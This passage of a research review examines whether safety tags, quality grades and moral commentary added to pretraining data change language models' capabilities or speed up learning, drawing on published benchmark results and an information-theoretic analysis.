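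- **Mathematical reasoning.** In Luo and colleagues' experiments, training only on correct answers raised the average on five benchmarks from 27.0 to 30.4. Training on all answers, with feedback in front, raised it to 28.8.
- **Robot control.** Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, used the same quality scores for filtering, weighting and labels. With one way of scoring whole demonstrations, labels beat ordinary training for all three robot models, with success rates of about 58.0% against 57.4%, 8.8% against 5.1% and 27.8% against 25.8%. The best method differed between models, though, and for one of them filtering beat labels in every matched comparison.

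Filtering may help language pretraining less when the model can learn from poor text anyway. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered web text with the unfiltered pool and described pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data. Labelling keeps all the text available, which is its main advantage over filtering when good text is scarce.

Luo and colleagues got a much larger improvement by generating new data. Their model wrote answers in response to requests for praise, GPT-5-nano wrote fresh feedback on them, and the model trained on the results. After several rounds, the average on the five mathematics benchmarks reached 38.7, about the same as the 38.4 from reinforcement learning with numerical scores from the same judge. The model still had a request for praise in its prompt at test time.

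### Judgements that need no prefix

Another approach turns the judgement into a reward, so that the model needs no label afterwards. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split each pretraining document into 128-token passages. The model wrote 16 versions of the next passage, and a judge compared them for quality. Training then made the best version more probable and the worst less probable.

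After continued training in this way, a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 50.8 on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 46.8 after ordinary training on the same text and 47.6 before any continued training. The model improved even though the test used no labels, whereas Introspective Training on Dolmino produced no gain in a label-free test.

However, it is not evidence of cheaper training. The run covered 512,000 passages, each with 16 versions that form 120 pairs, so comparing every pair once takes about 61 million judgements by a model with 120 billion parameters. The passages contain only about 66 million tokens. Tan and colleagues also tested a procedure that needs fewer judgements because it compares each version with a single reference version.

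In a separate run, the judge scored safety as well as quality. The average safety score rose from 75.5 with ordinary training on the same data to 91.1, and the average on standard benchmarks rose from 47.9 to 49.1. Because the reward combined the two judgements, the benchmark improvement may have come entirely from the quality judgement.

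## What do safety tags do to a model's capabilities?

A safety tag, the simplest alignment label, is a word or symbol that marks text as harmful or harmless. Tags make it much easier to keep a model from producing harmful text. In the main experiments, models trained with tags scored about as well on most general benchmarks as models trained without them. The results do not show that tags made learning faster, but most of the researchers were not looking for this effect, and some of their experiments could not have detected it.

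### "Good" and "bad" sentences

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. Besides the experiments on offensive language and Python style, they ran one on personal information, such as names and phone numbers. In each experiment, every sentence or line had a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, based on a program's score. In the offensive language experiment, a sentence was "good" only if a classifier gave it a toxicity probability of about 0.06% or less, so many harmless sentences had a "bad" tag.

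At test time, the model received the "good" tag and then wrote freely. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model, and the score was still falling when training ended. Tags worked better when introduced early. In the experiment on personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, but 0.0018 at best when the feedback began halfway through.

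The main measure of capability was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a model about 1,400 times larger. Korbak and colleagues had GPT-3 write 4,096 passages of up to 64 tokens and calculated

KL ≈ average of [log p_GPT-3(passage) − log p_model(passage)].

Lower scores are better. The first term is the same for every model, so this measure ranks models in the same order as their loss on GPT-3's text. For code, a 12-billion-parameter Codex model replaced GPT-3.

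The tags made the model slightly worse on this measure. Korbak and colleagues suspected this was because the model had learned from text with a tag on every sentence, while GPT-3's text has no tags. When they left the tag off a random 1% of sentences, the divergence improved slightly and alignment hardly changed. The experiments with web addresses left 10% of the text unlabelled, and leaving more than 1% untagged might have helped more here.

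Part of the penalty may come from the test's setup rather than a loss of ability. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" tag in front of GPT-3's passages. A model that has learned that this tag marks unusually safe text should give a lower probability to the ordinary text that GPT-3 often writes.

### Tags compared with other ways of using the scores

Korbak and colleagues also tested four methods that use the same scores without tags:

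- Filtering removes the worst documents and repeats the others to reach the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training makes each token of a bad sentence less probable.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each sentence by exp(score / β), where β is a constant, so that better sentences count for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the score that the model itself predicts.

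To find out what the models had learned, the researchers fine-tuned each one on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection. The tasks involve classifying text or rating its similarity, so the scores depend on how well a model represents language, not on what it tends to write.

| Training method | GLUE average, offensive-language experiment | GLUE average, personal-information experiment |
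|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |

For comparison, a network with random parameters scored 53.4 after the same fine-tuning, and the original GPT-2 scored 76.0. The standard deviation across three fine-tuning runs was 0.6 to 0.9 points for the ordinary and tagged models, so the tags made no clear difference.

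The two weighting methods may have scored very low in the first experiment partly because their runs used batches 16 times larger than the others, so the models received a sixteenth as many updates. In the second experiment, where all batches were the same size, both methods came within about two points of ordinary training.

Filtering was the strongest alternative to tags. It produced better-formatted code than tags did, but it had the largest divergence penalty of any method in the experiments on code and personal information. The weighting methods improved alignment only slightly. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive language but poorly in the other two experiments.

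The tagged models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones on LAMBADA, but the tagged code model did worse on HumanEval. The test format may explain some of that gap. During training, almost every line of code had its own tag, but in the test the model received one "good" tag at the start and could not produce any more. It may also matter that the tags rated formatting, which is weak evidence that a program works. The quality grades that brought Cui and colleagues large gains in programming covered more than style.

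Developers have since looked for other ways to train models on bad text without teaching them to imitate it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) adjusts the training objective token by token, so that the model can use risky text as context but does not learn to produce it. The paper leaves pretraining from scratch to future work.

### Tags on a minority of the text

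Korbak and colleagues kept the tag in place for some of their capability tests. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested capabilities without any label, on models that had much more training. These models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 190 or 300 billion tokens (96 or 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens).

One version of the labels was a rounded toxicity score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other was a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Only samples with clearly high or low toxicity could receive a label, and some of those went without. In total, 79% of samples had no label in the first version and 65% had none in the second. The model therefore trained on plenty of unlabelled text and needed no cooldown.

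The labels did not lower the average score on five general benchmarks, but any gain was below 1%, and filtering did about as well. To make the comparison fair, Prabhumoye and colleagues added new non-toxic samples to replace the 4% that the filter removed.

The written labels helped more with a closely related skill, recognising offensive or insulting posts. The average score on four tests of this skill, again without labels, rose by 1.3%. The labels seem to have helped the model learn the distinction they mark, with little effect on anything else.

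As with quality grades, the effect on the model's own writing depended heavily on including the label at test time. When a non-toxic instruction preceded the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. Most of that reduction disappeared without the instruction.

### A tag scattered through harmful passages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a tag with several changes to the training data for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the risks. It turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles on why such requests are wrong. Those articles are closer to written moral comments than to tags.

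The tag was a single special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it only in harmful passages, at random positions, so that it made up 5% of the tokens in each passage.

This placement makes the tag both a prediction target and a hint. Before the first copy, the model has to judge from the text alone whether a tag is likely. The first copy appears after about 20 tokens on average and shows that the text is unsafe, because safe text never contains a tag. Later copies appear at random positions, so even a perfect model would give the tag a 5% chance at each position, which adds about 0.2 nats per position to the loss. Most copies therefore give the model no further practice in recognising harm, although they may still affect how it processes the surrounding text.

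The tag also makes a new way of generating text possible, called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search develops several drafts at once and keeps the most probable. The safe version works as follows:

1. Extend each draft with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended draft, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the drafts with the highest probabilities.
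4. Keep the most probable of the remaining drafts and repeat.

Suppose the model is continuing the landlord's post. One draft reads "bill them for the whole room" and has a 3% chance of being followed by the tag. Another reads "send them a copy of the photographs" and has a 0.1% chance. The search can drop the first draft even if it continues the post more naturally. The method needs extra compute whenever someone uses the model, because the model has to evaluate drafts that the search discards.

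The next table combines the safety and capability results. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after it was fine-tuned on school mathematics. Such fine-tuning often weakens safety training even though the examples are harmless.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
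| Safe and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% | Not reported |

Maini and colleagues conclude that their approach does not reduce performance on standard benchmarks. The table supports this for the changes to the data, but it has no capability score for the tag. Their separate tests of the tag measured only attack success. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%. A model first trained with the tag during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% when the tag was present from pretraining.

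Adding rewritten pages, which are new text rather than labels, produced the highest benchmark average. Also adding refusals and moral education lowered the average by 0.6 points, and GSM8K accounted for more than half of that drop. Differences this small are hard to interpret. All four models scored close to random guessing on two of the nine benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, so faster learning could hardly have shown up in those scores.

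### When to introduce the tag and the rewritten data

If safety data helped a model learn, adding it earlier should make the final model more capable. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three models began receiving rewritten pages, refusals and other safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and saw only safe pages before that. A fourth model trained only on safe pages throughout.

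| Safety data introduced after | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.5 |
| Never | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

Sam and colleagues describe early introduction as "mildly beneficial on average" and attribute the benefit to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic text rather than to the tag. They also point out that models with an earlier start trained on more of the synthetic text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

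Most of the benefit comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The model with safety data from the start beat the model without any by 1.1 points, but by only 0.2 points without TriviaQA. The scores also don't rise steadily with the amount of safety data. The model that received it after 60% of training did worse than the one that never received it.

The earlier experiment by Maini and colleagues included almost the same comparison, between safe pages alone and the full set of rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. On the same seven benchmarks, the full set was ahead by only 0.1 points, and it was 1.3 points behind on TriviaQA. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Sam and colleagues gave no solved examples in the TriviaQA prompt, so a model had to infer that a question calls for a short answer. Training on conversations between a user and an assistant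 could teach that without adding any knowledge.

The timing had clearer effects on safety. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through training. With Safe Beam Search, they were safest when it started at 0%. Using tags from the start also made it easiest for a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless text from the model's internal activations. The tags therefore change what the model represents, but this doesn't necessarily make other things easier to learn.

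### Could these experiments have detected a speed-up?

The one-third saving in tokens from web addresses corresponded to a difference of only about one point in the benchmark average. To detect a similar saving from a tag, an experiment would need to change only the tag, keep the amount of training equal, measure ability several times during training and repeat the runs.

| Experiment | Capability test of the tag alone | Equal training | Measured during training | Repeated pretraining runs |
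|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, divergence from GPT-3 | None reported |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by number of samples | Two amounts of data | Four combinations of model and data size |
| Maini and colleagues | No | Same training setup | No | None reported |
| Sam and colleagues | No | Yes | No | None reported |

Korbak and colleagues came closest to a fair test. After the same number of tokens, their tagged model had a slightly higher divergence than the ordinary model, when it should have had a lower one if tags made learning much faster. Their results are good evidence against a large speed-up in small models, but they don't rule out a saving of 20–30%, because fine-tuning alone made GLUE scores vary by almost as much as such a saving would raise them. Prabhumoye and colleagues add evidence from larger models and label-free tests, where tags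 produced no greater gain than filtering.

Comparisons that hold the amount of training equal also leave out the compute used to label the data. As a rule of thumb, scoring a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on it. Korbak and colleagues scored offensive language with a 124-million-parameter classifier, the same size as the model they were training, so labelling took about a third as much compute as training. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so scoring a token took about 1.4 times as much compute as training on it.

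More recent work on tags has focused on control. *Steerable by Design* replaces "good" and "bad" with 844 features that describe what the next stretch of text is about. Its 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on most benchmarks than a similar ordinary model. The paper attributes this to repeating the training data almost ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining.

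Sam and colleagues trained one set of models with the tag and another without it, so they may already have most of what a direct test needs. They published only one set of capability scores and did not compare the two sets of models. Benchmark scores for both sets at several points in training would show whether the tag affects learning speed, provided both sets trained on the same harmful passages. Detecting a one-point difference would probably take several runs with the tag and several without it, and each run used 32 processors for six or seven days.

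## What do written moral reflections do to a model's capabilities?

A written comment can explain why a text is bad, which gives a model more to learn than a harm tag that only marks it as bad. Comments are therefore more likely than tags to speed up pretraining. In the main experiment on this idea, adding comments to about a tenth of the training documents made the finished model better aligned and left its general benchmark scores about the same. This is evidence that the alignment tax is low, but not that the model learned faster.

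### Comments in the assistant's voice

Developers usually give a chatbot its character in post-training, after the model has already learned from text by all kinds of people. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2026), Aydin and colleagues proposed shaping the assistant from the start of training instead. Several of them then put the idea into practice with Minder and colleagues in an August 2026 paper on Synthetic Persona Pretraining.

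A language model with 35 billion parameters wrote the comments, using a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. It wrote in the voice of the future assistant and cited any relevant articles. It commented on every document that a classifier had rated as harmful, and on harmless documents with the same total number of tokens, for a total of 51.4 million documents. Without the harmless documents, the model being trained might have linked moral judgement only with harmful text. The comments added 2.7 billion tokens, or about 0.55%, to a training set of 500 billion.

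When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents with the most harmful rating, it confirmed the rating for 2.7% and found 61% to be benign, including source code and safety data sheets. These rating errors did little damage because the comment writer judged each text independently of its rating, but they mean that well under half of the comments concern seriously harmful text.

Writing the comments took about 13,000 processor hours, roughly twice the 6,300 hours needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model on the whole training set. A developer can reuse the comments, though, and writing them takes no more compute when the trained model is larger.

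### A comment that later text cannot use

Suppose the comment writer sees only the first sentence of the landlord's post, about billing a tenant for the whole carpet. The training document might then read:

> When a tenant moves out, photograph the worst patch of carpet and bill them for the whole room. *I would not charge someone for damage they did not cause. This relies on tenants not asking questions.* Most people never ask for a receipt.

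The comment would make the last sentence easier to predict, so Minder and colleagues blocked the model's attention from the rest of the document to the comment. They also numbered the later tokens as if the comment were not there. The model therefore predicts "Most people never ask for a receipt" from the landlord's words alone.

Despite its position in the middle of the document, the comment therefore works purely as an appended label, and the method needs no cooldown.

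A special token comes before each comment and later marks the start of the assistant's turn. The training loss excludes this token, so the model learns what to write after it but doesn't learn to insert it into a document.

### Five versions of the same training run

Minder and colleagues trained five variants with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and five with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

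| Variant | Harmful documents count towards the loss | When the model trains on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Never |
| Filtered | No | Never |
| Early | Yes | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Yes | In the final stage only |
| Early and late | Yes | Throughout, then again in the final stage |

The ordinary, filtered and early runs used the same documents in the same order, and their batches differed only in the comments. The filtered run kept the harmful documents in place but excluded them from the loss.

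The comparison between "early" and "late" isolates the effect of timing. In the late run, the model went through the annotated documents a second time with only the comments counting towards the loss, so both models trained on exactly the same set of tokens but learned from the comments at different times. Compute was matched less closely, because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence. At the larger size, the final stage of the two late runs took about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the stage it replaced.

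All five models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. The model that wrote the comments also wrote the assistant's answers, using the same constitution and a similar first-person style.

### Better choices and similar benchmark scores

At the larger size, the early model chose the option that followed the constitution in 66.7% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Random guessing would score 25%. In moral dilemmas that training had not targeted, the early model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often, while the late model did about as well as the ordinary one. All three models with comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than those without.

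Some of the gains depended on scale. The smaller early model improved by only about 2 points on the dilemmas. Even at the larger size, the ordinary model did best on dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction by humans.

Minder and colleagues measured general capability with nine benchmarks before post-training and seven after it, covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and following instructions. They present the scores mainly as charts, and report these results:

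| Comparison | Effect on capability |
|---|---|
| Five variants, before and after post-training | Broadly similar scores at both sizes |
| The two variants with late comments | A small drop at the larger size, none at the smaller |
| Rewritten or original answers in post-training | Averages differ by at most 1.6 points |
| Finished model with its refusal mechanism or chat format removed | Averages change by at most 3 points |

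The drop in the late variants could be random variation. Or the model may have used some of its capacity to represent the assistant's character instead of facts, as Minder and colleagues suggest. The late variants also had a different final stage, which could have caused the drop.

### Preserved capabilities and faster learning

Similar final scores suggest that the comments did not reduce the model's capabilities. They also make a large acceleration unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

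The one-third saving from web addresses corresponded to only one benchmark point, and a difference of that size could still count as "broadly similar" here. The error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so a small drop or a small gain might be due to chance.

Scores over the course of training would be more informative, but Minder and colleagues published them only for two alignment tests, not for general capabilities. On the constitution questions, the early model scored close to the ordinary one throughout pretraining and ended it at 52.1% against 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the 11-point gap appeared only after post-training. So the early model did not clearly learn faster during pretraining, even on the test closest to the subject of the comments. On the dilemmas, it had a small but steady advantage, averaging 3.9 points.

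Other researchers could fill the gap in the capability results by running the benchmarks on the early and ordinary models at the same points in training. Minder and colleagues released checkpoints for their models, and the model page for dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base*, the larger early model, offers 11 between about 49 billion and 500 billion tokens.

A difference between a single pair of runs could still be due to chance. At the smaller size, each run takes 790 processor hours, so four runs with comments and four without would take about as much compute as one run at the larger size. They could also reuse existing comments. Minder and colleagues also trained a small model on short summaries in place of moral comments. Comparing its benchmark scores with those of the other small models would help show whether any gain came from the moral content or from extra text about each document.

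The quality of the comments may limit what a model can learn from them, because a comment that only names a rule gives the model little that could help it predict other text. An earlier report on the smaller models by Minder, Jiao and colleagues found "no apparent capability hit" on five benchmarks. A reader replied that the comments read like the work of a high-school student who has to say something ethical about a text, because they named the moral issue and cited an article but rarely explained why the article mattered. One of the researchers agreed that better comments should help, especially in larger models, but said that annotating millions of documents with the best available models would be too expensive.

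### Why post-training has to match the comments

The alignment gains depend on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They define a persona as the traits, values and habits of style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, so post-training has to connect the assistant to the one in the comments.

A simple formula shows why the connection matters:

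p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, persona) · p(persona | question), summed over the personas the model can imitate.

The comments improve the first factor for one persona. Post-training largely determines the second, which is how likely the model is to answer as that persona.

Suppose a landlord asks the chatbot how much to bill for the carpet. The persona in the comments would give honest advice 90% of the time, and the other personas 50% of the time. If post-training gives the first persona a weight of 80%, the chatbot gives honest advice 82% of the time. If the weight is 20%, this falls to 58%, even though the model learned the same things in pretraining.

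To test this, Minder and colleagues repeated post-training with the same questions but used the original datasets' answers, which were not in the style of the comments. The early model lost most of its advantage on the moral dilemmas. For the model with early and late comments, the average success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12% to 39%. Some of that rise was unrelated to binding, because the original answers also led to worse results in models that had never seen a comment.

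In a second test, Minder and colleagues looked for values that could only have come from pretraining. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, trained the model on the rest, and asked questions to which the article applied. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the ordinary model never cited it.

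The special token's contribution is less clear. Minder and colleagues found in their earlier report that the safety gain disappeared when post-training used a different token to mark the assistant's turn. In the later experiments, changing the token had a small effect, and the style of the answers mattered much more.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. After the models trained on 60,000 chemistry examples, plain harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%, with or without comments in pretraining. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The early models kept their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, so the chemistry training weakened their refusals more than their values.

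Persona binding makes it harder to treat an alignment gain as evidence of better learning. Every conversation with the finished model contains the token that came before the comments, and that token cues the persona. The capability tests run before post-training did not include this cue, so they are the proper label-free tests, and the variants scored about the same on them.

### Short verdicts at regular intervals

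Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested a simpler kind of reflection. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, works as follows:

1. A program splits each document between sentences into segments of, for example, up to 100 words.
2. A small classifier judges each segment.
3. The program inserts the verdict after the segment. It is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". A token that ends the text follows every unsafe verdict.
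4. Post-training uses answers with the same kind of verdicts in them.

After training, the model still labels its own text as it writes, and it can stop after labeling something unsafe. These labels add a few tokens to every answer.

The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Models with verdicts in their pretraining data detected 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for models that had verdicts only in post-training. Slightly more of the warnings from the first group were false alarms. The gap in detection was smaller for larger models because they learned to recognise unsafe answers quickly from post-training alone. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer of a large model might get most of the benefit by adding verdicts only to a later part of the pretraining data.

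Li and colleagues report that the method also preserved the models' general capability. Their most precise capability figures come from an experiment with an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which they trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens. Some texts named a drug and then its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Others named an effect and then a drug that causes it, which counts as harmful when the effect is dangerous, because a poisoner could use the text to choose a drug.

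When only the harmful texts were removed, the models could still work out the dangerous answers by reversing what they had learned about side effects, and 31% of attacks succeeded when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With verdicts, the model scored 75.0% on safe questions, and the same attack succeeded 7.6% of the time.

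The model therefore kept far more of its capability with the verdicts than with strict filtering. The difference between 75.0% and 73.5% is weak evidence that the verdicts also helped it learn, and Li and colleagues describe the result as preserved performance.

There are also reasons to expect that such verdicts would speed up learning very little on real text. The educational web pages had already been filtered for safety, so nearly every verdict should be "Safe". If one segment in 100 were unsafe, a model that knew only this rate would have an average loss of 0.06 nats per verdict, so most verdicts would teach it almost nothing.

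### Whole documents about well-behaved AI

A developer can also add new documents instead of commenting on existing ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice and colleagues increased the share of training text about AI systems that behave well, so that the model would expect AIs to behave that way. The resulting models took far fewer misaligned actions, and their average score across seven benchmarks fell by at most 4 points.

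This method is meant to change what a model expects an AI to do, and it doesn't involve the model evaluating the rest of its training data. Four points would be a substantial alignment tax if they reflect a real loss of ability. However, the models, data and benchmarks differ from those in the experiments with comments, so the figures can't show which method reduces ability less.

### Could commentary make a model more intelligent?

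A more ambitious hypothesis is that evaluative commentary would improve a model's intelligence as well as its values. Careful readers ask questions, notice mistakes and have sudden insights, but they write down very little of this. A developer could have a current model write out such thoughts and insert them into the training text. The next model might then think this way by habit and write better thoughts for training its successor.

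Synthetic Persona Pretraining is the closest test so far, and it does not support the claim about intelligence. A model trained on 51 million evaluative comments scored about the same on general benchmarks as one trained on none. If adding a few moral sentences to a tenth of the documents made a model much more capable, the scores should have differed visibly.

However, the hypothesis calls for richer commentary, with questions and criticism throughout the text. These comments averaged 53 tokens, dealt only with values and appeared once per document. The model also could not use them to understand the text that followed, which is one of the main ways that thinking while reading helps a reader. Safety Reflection Pretraining adds reflections at regular intervals, but each one is only a verdict. The quality critiques that Cui and colleagues placed before documents are closer in content to what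 the hypothesis describes, but their models improved only when the prompt included a critique or grade.

One version of the proposal would begin every thought with the same few statements of good character, such as a declaration of care for all people. These statements might help keep the assistant's persona consistent, but they are unlikely to speed up learning, because a model soon learns to predict a fixed passage almost perfectly. After that, the passage still takes compute to process but produces almost no gradient.

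## Where does a measured speed-up come from?

No alignment label has yet clearly sped up pretraining, but labelling text with its web address or a quality grade has raised benchmark scores, and moral comments might do so too in a larger experiment. A higher score could come from the moral content itself, but it could also come from the labels sorting the training text into useful groups, adding well-written text or letting the developer request better answers. Developers can test these explanations by changing the labels in controlled ways.

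### The most a label can save an ideal predictor

An ideal predictor knows the true probability of every text and has nothing left to learn. Without a label, its average loss on a document X is the entropy H(X), the average of −log p(X). With a label L in its context, its average loss is the conditional entropy H(X | L). The saving is the mutual information of text and label:

I(X; L) = H(X) − H(X | L)

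By the chain rule, H(L) + H(X | L) = H(X) + H(L | X), so the saving also equals

I(X; L) = H(L) − H(L | X) ≤ H(L).

H(L | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the whole document is known, and it can't be negative. The label therefore never saves more than its own entropy, which is at most log k for a label with k possible values.

A 1,000-token document at 2.5 nats per token has a total loss of 2,500 nats. A short label can reduce that by only a small amount, as the table shows.

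| Label | Largest possible saving | Share of 2,500 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.69 nats | 0.03% |
| Five-level grade | 1.61 nats | 0.06% |
| One of 1,000 topics | 6.9 nats | 0.3% |
| Critique of 50 tokens, at 2.5 nats each | 125 nats | 5% |

A good/bad tag saves at most about a quarter of the loss on a single token. The limit is lower when some labels are much more common than others. The classifier that Minder and colleagues used rated 77.4% of documents as completely safe and only 4.7% as harmful. Its six-level score has an entropy of 0.82 nats, less than half the 1.79 nats it would have if all six levels were equally common.

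The tight limit does not apply to long critiques, because they can repeat or describe parts of the text. They may still save far less than 125 nats, because much of a critique's entropy comes from arbitrary choices of wording. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the judge's overall comment on an algebra explanation was "Strong educational value and accuracy offset minor polish and precision issues", which would fit thousands of other documents. The comment on a geometry text at least mentioned "introductory geometry", which helps to predict the words that follow.

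This kind of help also depends on having the label at test time. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels had a substantially lower loss only when the test also included labels.

### Why a learner can gain more

A real model's average loss is H(X) plus an excess from what it has not yet learned. The information limit applies only to H(X). A label that speeds up learning reduces the excess, which can be much larger than that limit. In the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, another 80 billion tokens of ordinary training lowered perplexity from 13.2 to 12.9. That is a drop of about 23 nats per 1,000 tokens, 14 times the most that a five-level grade could lower an ideal predictor's loss.

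An example with coins shows how this can happen. Each document records two tosses of one coin and has a label that identifies the kind of coin. Half the coins land heads 60% of the time, and the other half land tails 60% of the time. The learner is given the fact that the two kinds are equally biased in opposite directions, but it has to estimate how strong the bias is.

The label reduces an ideal predictor's loss by only 0.04 nats out of 1.39, or about 3%. A learner with labels can estimate the coins' bias by counting how often each kind lands on its favoured side. With m documents of two tosses each, the variance of this estimate is 0.24 / (2m), or 0.12 / m. Without labels, the learner's only evidence is how often the two tosses match, which is 52% of the time for these coins and 50% for fair ones. The variance is then about 1.56 / m, so the learner needs 13 times as many documents to be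 equally precise. The benefit of training with labels remains when the test has none, because a better estimate of the bias gives a better prediction of the second toss from the first.

The label helps so much here because two tosses reveal very little about the kind of coin. With 1,000 tosses per document, the learner could easily tell the coins apart, and labels would help almost not at all. Many web pages are closer to the 1,000-toss case. A long page full of threats is clearly harmful even without a tag, so a harm tag is most likely to speed up learning on short or ambiguous texts.

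The coin example shows that a one-word label can greatly reduce the amount of training data needed, but pretraining experiments have not yet shown this effect in the loss. Gao and colleagues found that adding web addresses to the training text raised benchmark scores but did not improve perplexity.

### Six causes and five controls

At least six causes could raise a model's scores after training with labels:

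- The labels group similar texts, so the model doesn't have to work out which texts belong together.
- The labels mark better texts, and the model spends more of its limited capacity on them.
- The judge model passes on some of its skill. For example, a judge that recognises a faulty proof supplies knowledge that the trained model lacks.
- Written labels add synthetic text that may be better than the average web page.
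- The developer uses a label at test time to request better behaviour, although the model has learned no more than an ordinary one.
- The moral content itself helps, because understanding why advice is dishonest also helps the model predict what people do and say.

A developer can test for these causes with five controls. The first replaces each distinct label with its own random string, and the second shuffles the original labels between documents. The third withholds labels at test time, the fourth uses a weaker judge, and the fifth uses the labels only to filter the text. The table gives my predictions for the gain under each control, assuming only one cause is at work.

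| Cause | Random strings | Shuffled labels | No label at test | Weaker judge | Filtering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Mostly remains | Disappears |
| Capacity for better texts | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Shrinks | Mostly remains |
| Judge's skill | Remains for grades, disappears for comments | Disappears | Remains | Shrinks | Partly remains |
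| Synthetic text | Disappears | Mostly remains | Remains | Shrinks | Disappears |
| Requesting better behaviour | Remains | Disappears | Disappears | Shrinks | Partly remains |
| Moral content | Remains for tags, disappears for comments | Disappears | Remains | Shrinks | Disappears |

Replacing a harm tag with a random string hides the tag's meaning but still separates harmful from harmless text. To distinguish the effect of moral content from the effect of grouping, a developer also needs a non-moral tag that divides the text into groups of the same sizes. For short grades, the explanations based on the judge's skill and on capacity for better texts lead to almost the same predictions, so these five controls can't reliably distinguish them.

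### Which causes fit the published results?

Using web addresses as labels requires no judge model and adds no synthetic text. The gain remained when Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with random strings and tested without labels, which leaves grouping and capacity as the main possible explanations. Every page from a domain kept the same random string, so the strings still grouped pages by domain. Filtering the data helped less than adding addresses, which slightly favours grouping, although the data had already been filtered once.

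The gain from quality grades fits requesting better behaviour, since it disappeared when Cui and colleagues tested their main model without a prefix. Their analysis of programming errors shows what the prefix changed. On HumanEval, a model specialised in code gave these results:

| Result | No prefix | "Medium-low" prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 37.5% | 44.8% |
| Wrong answer | 42.7% | 45.2% |
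| Undefined name | 14.7% | 3.1% |

The prefix made the model much less likely to write programs that crashed because of an undefined name, though wrong answers became slightly more common. On MBPP, the pass rate rose by 12.7 points while undefined-name errors fell by almost 12. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding this one error, which is useful but doesn't require the model to have learned more about programming.

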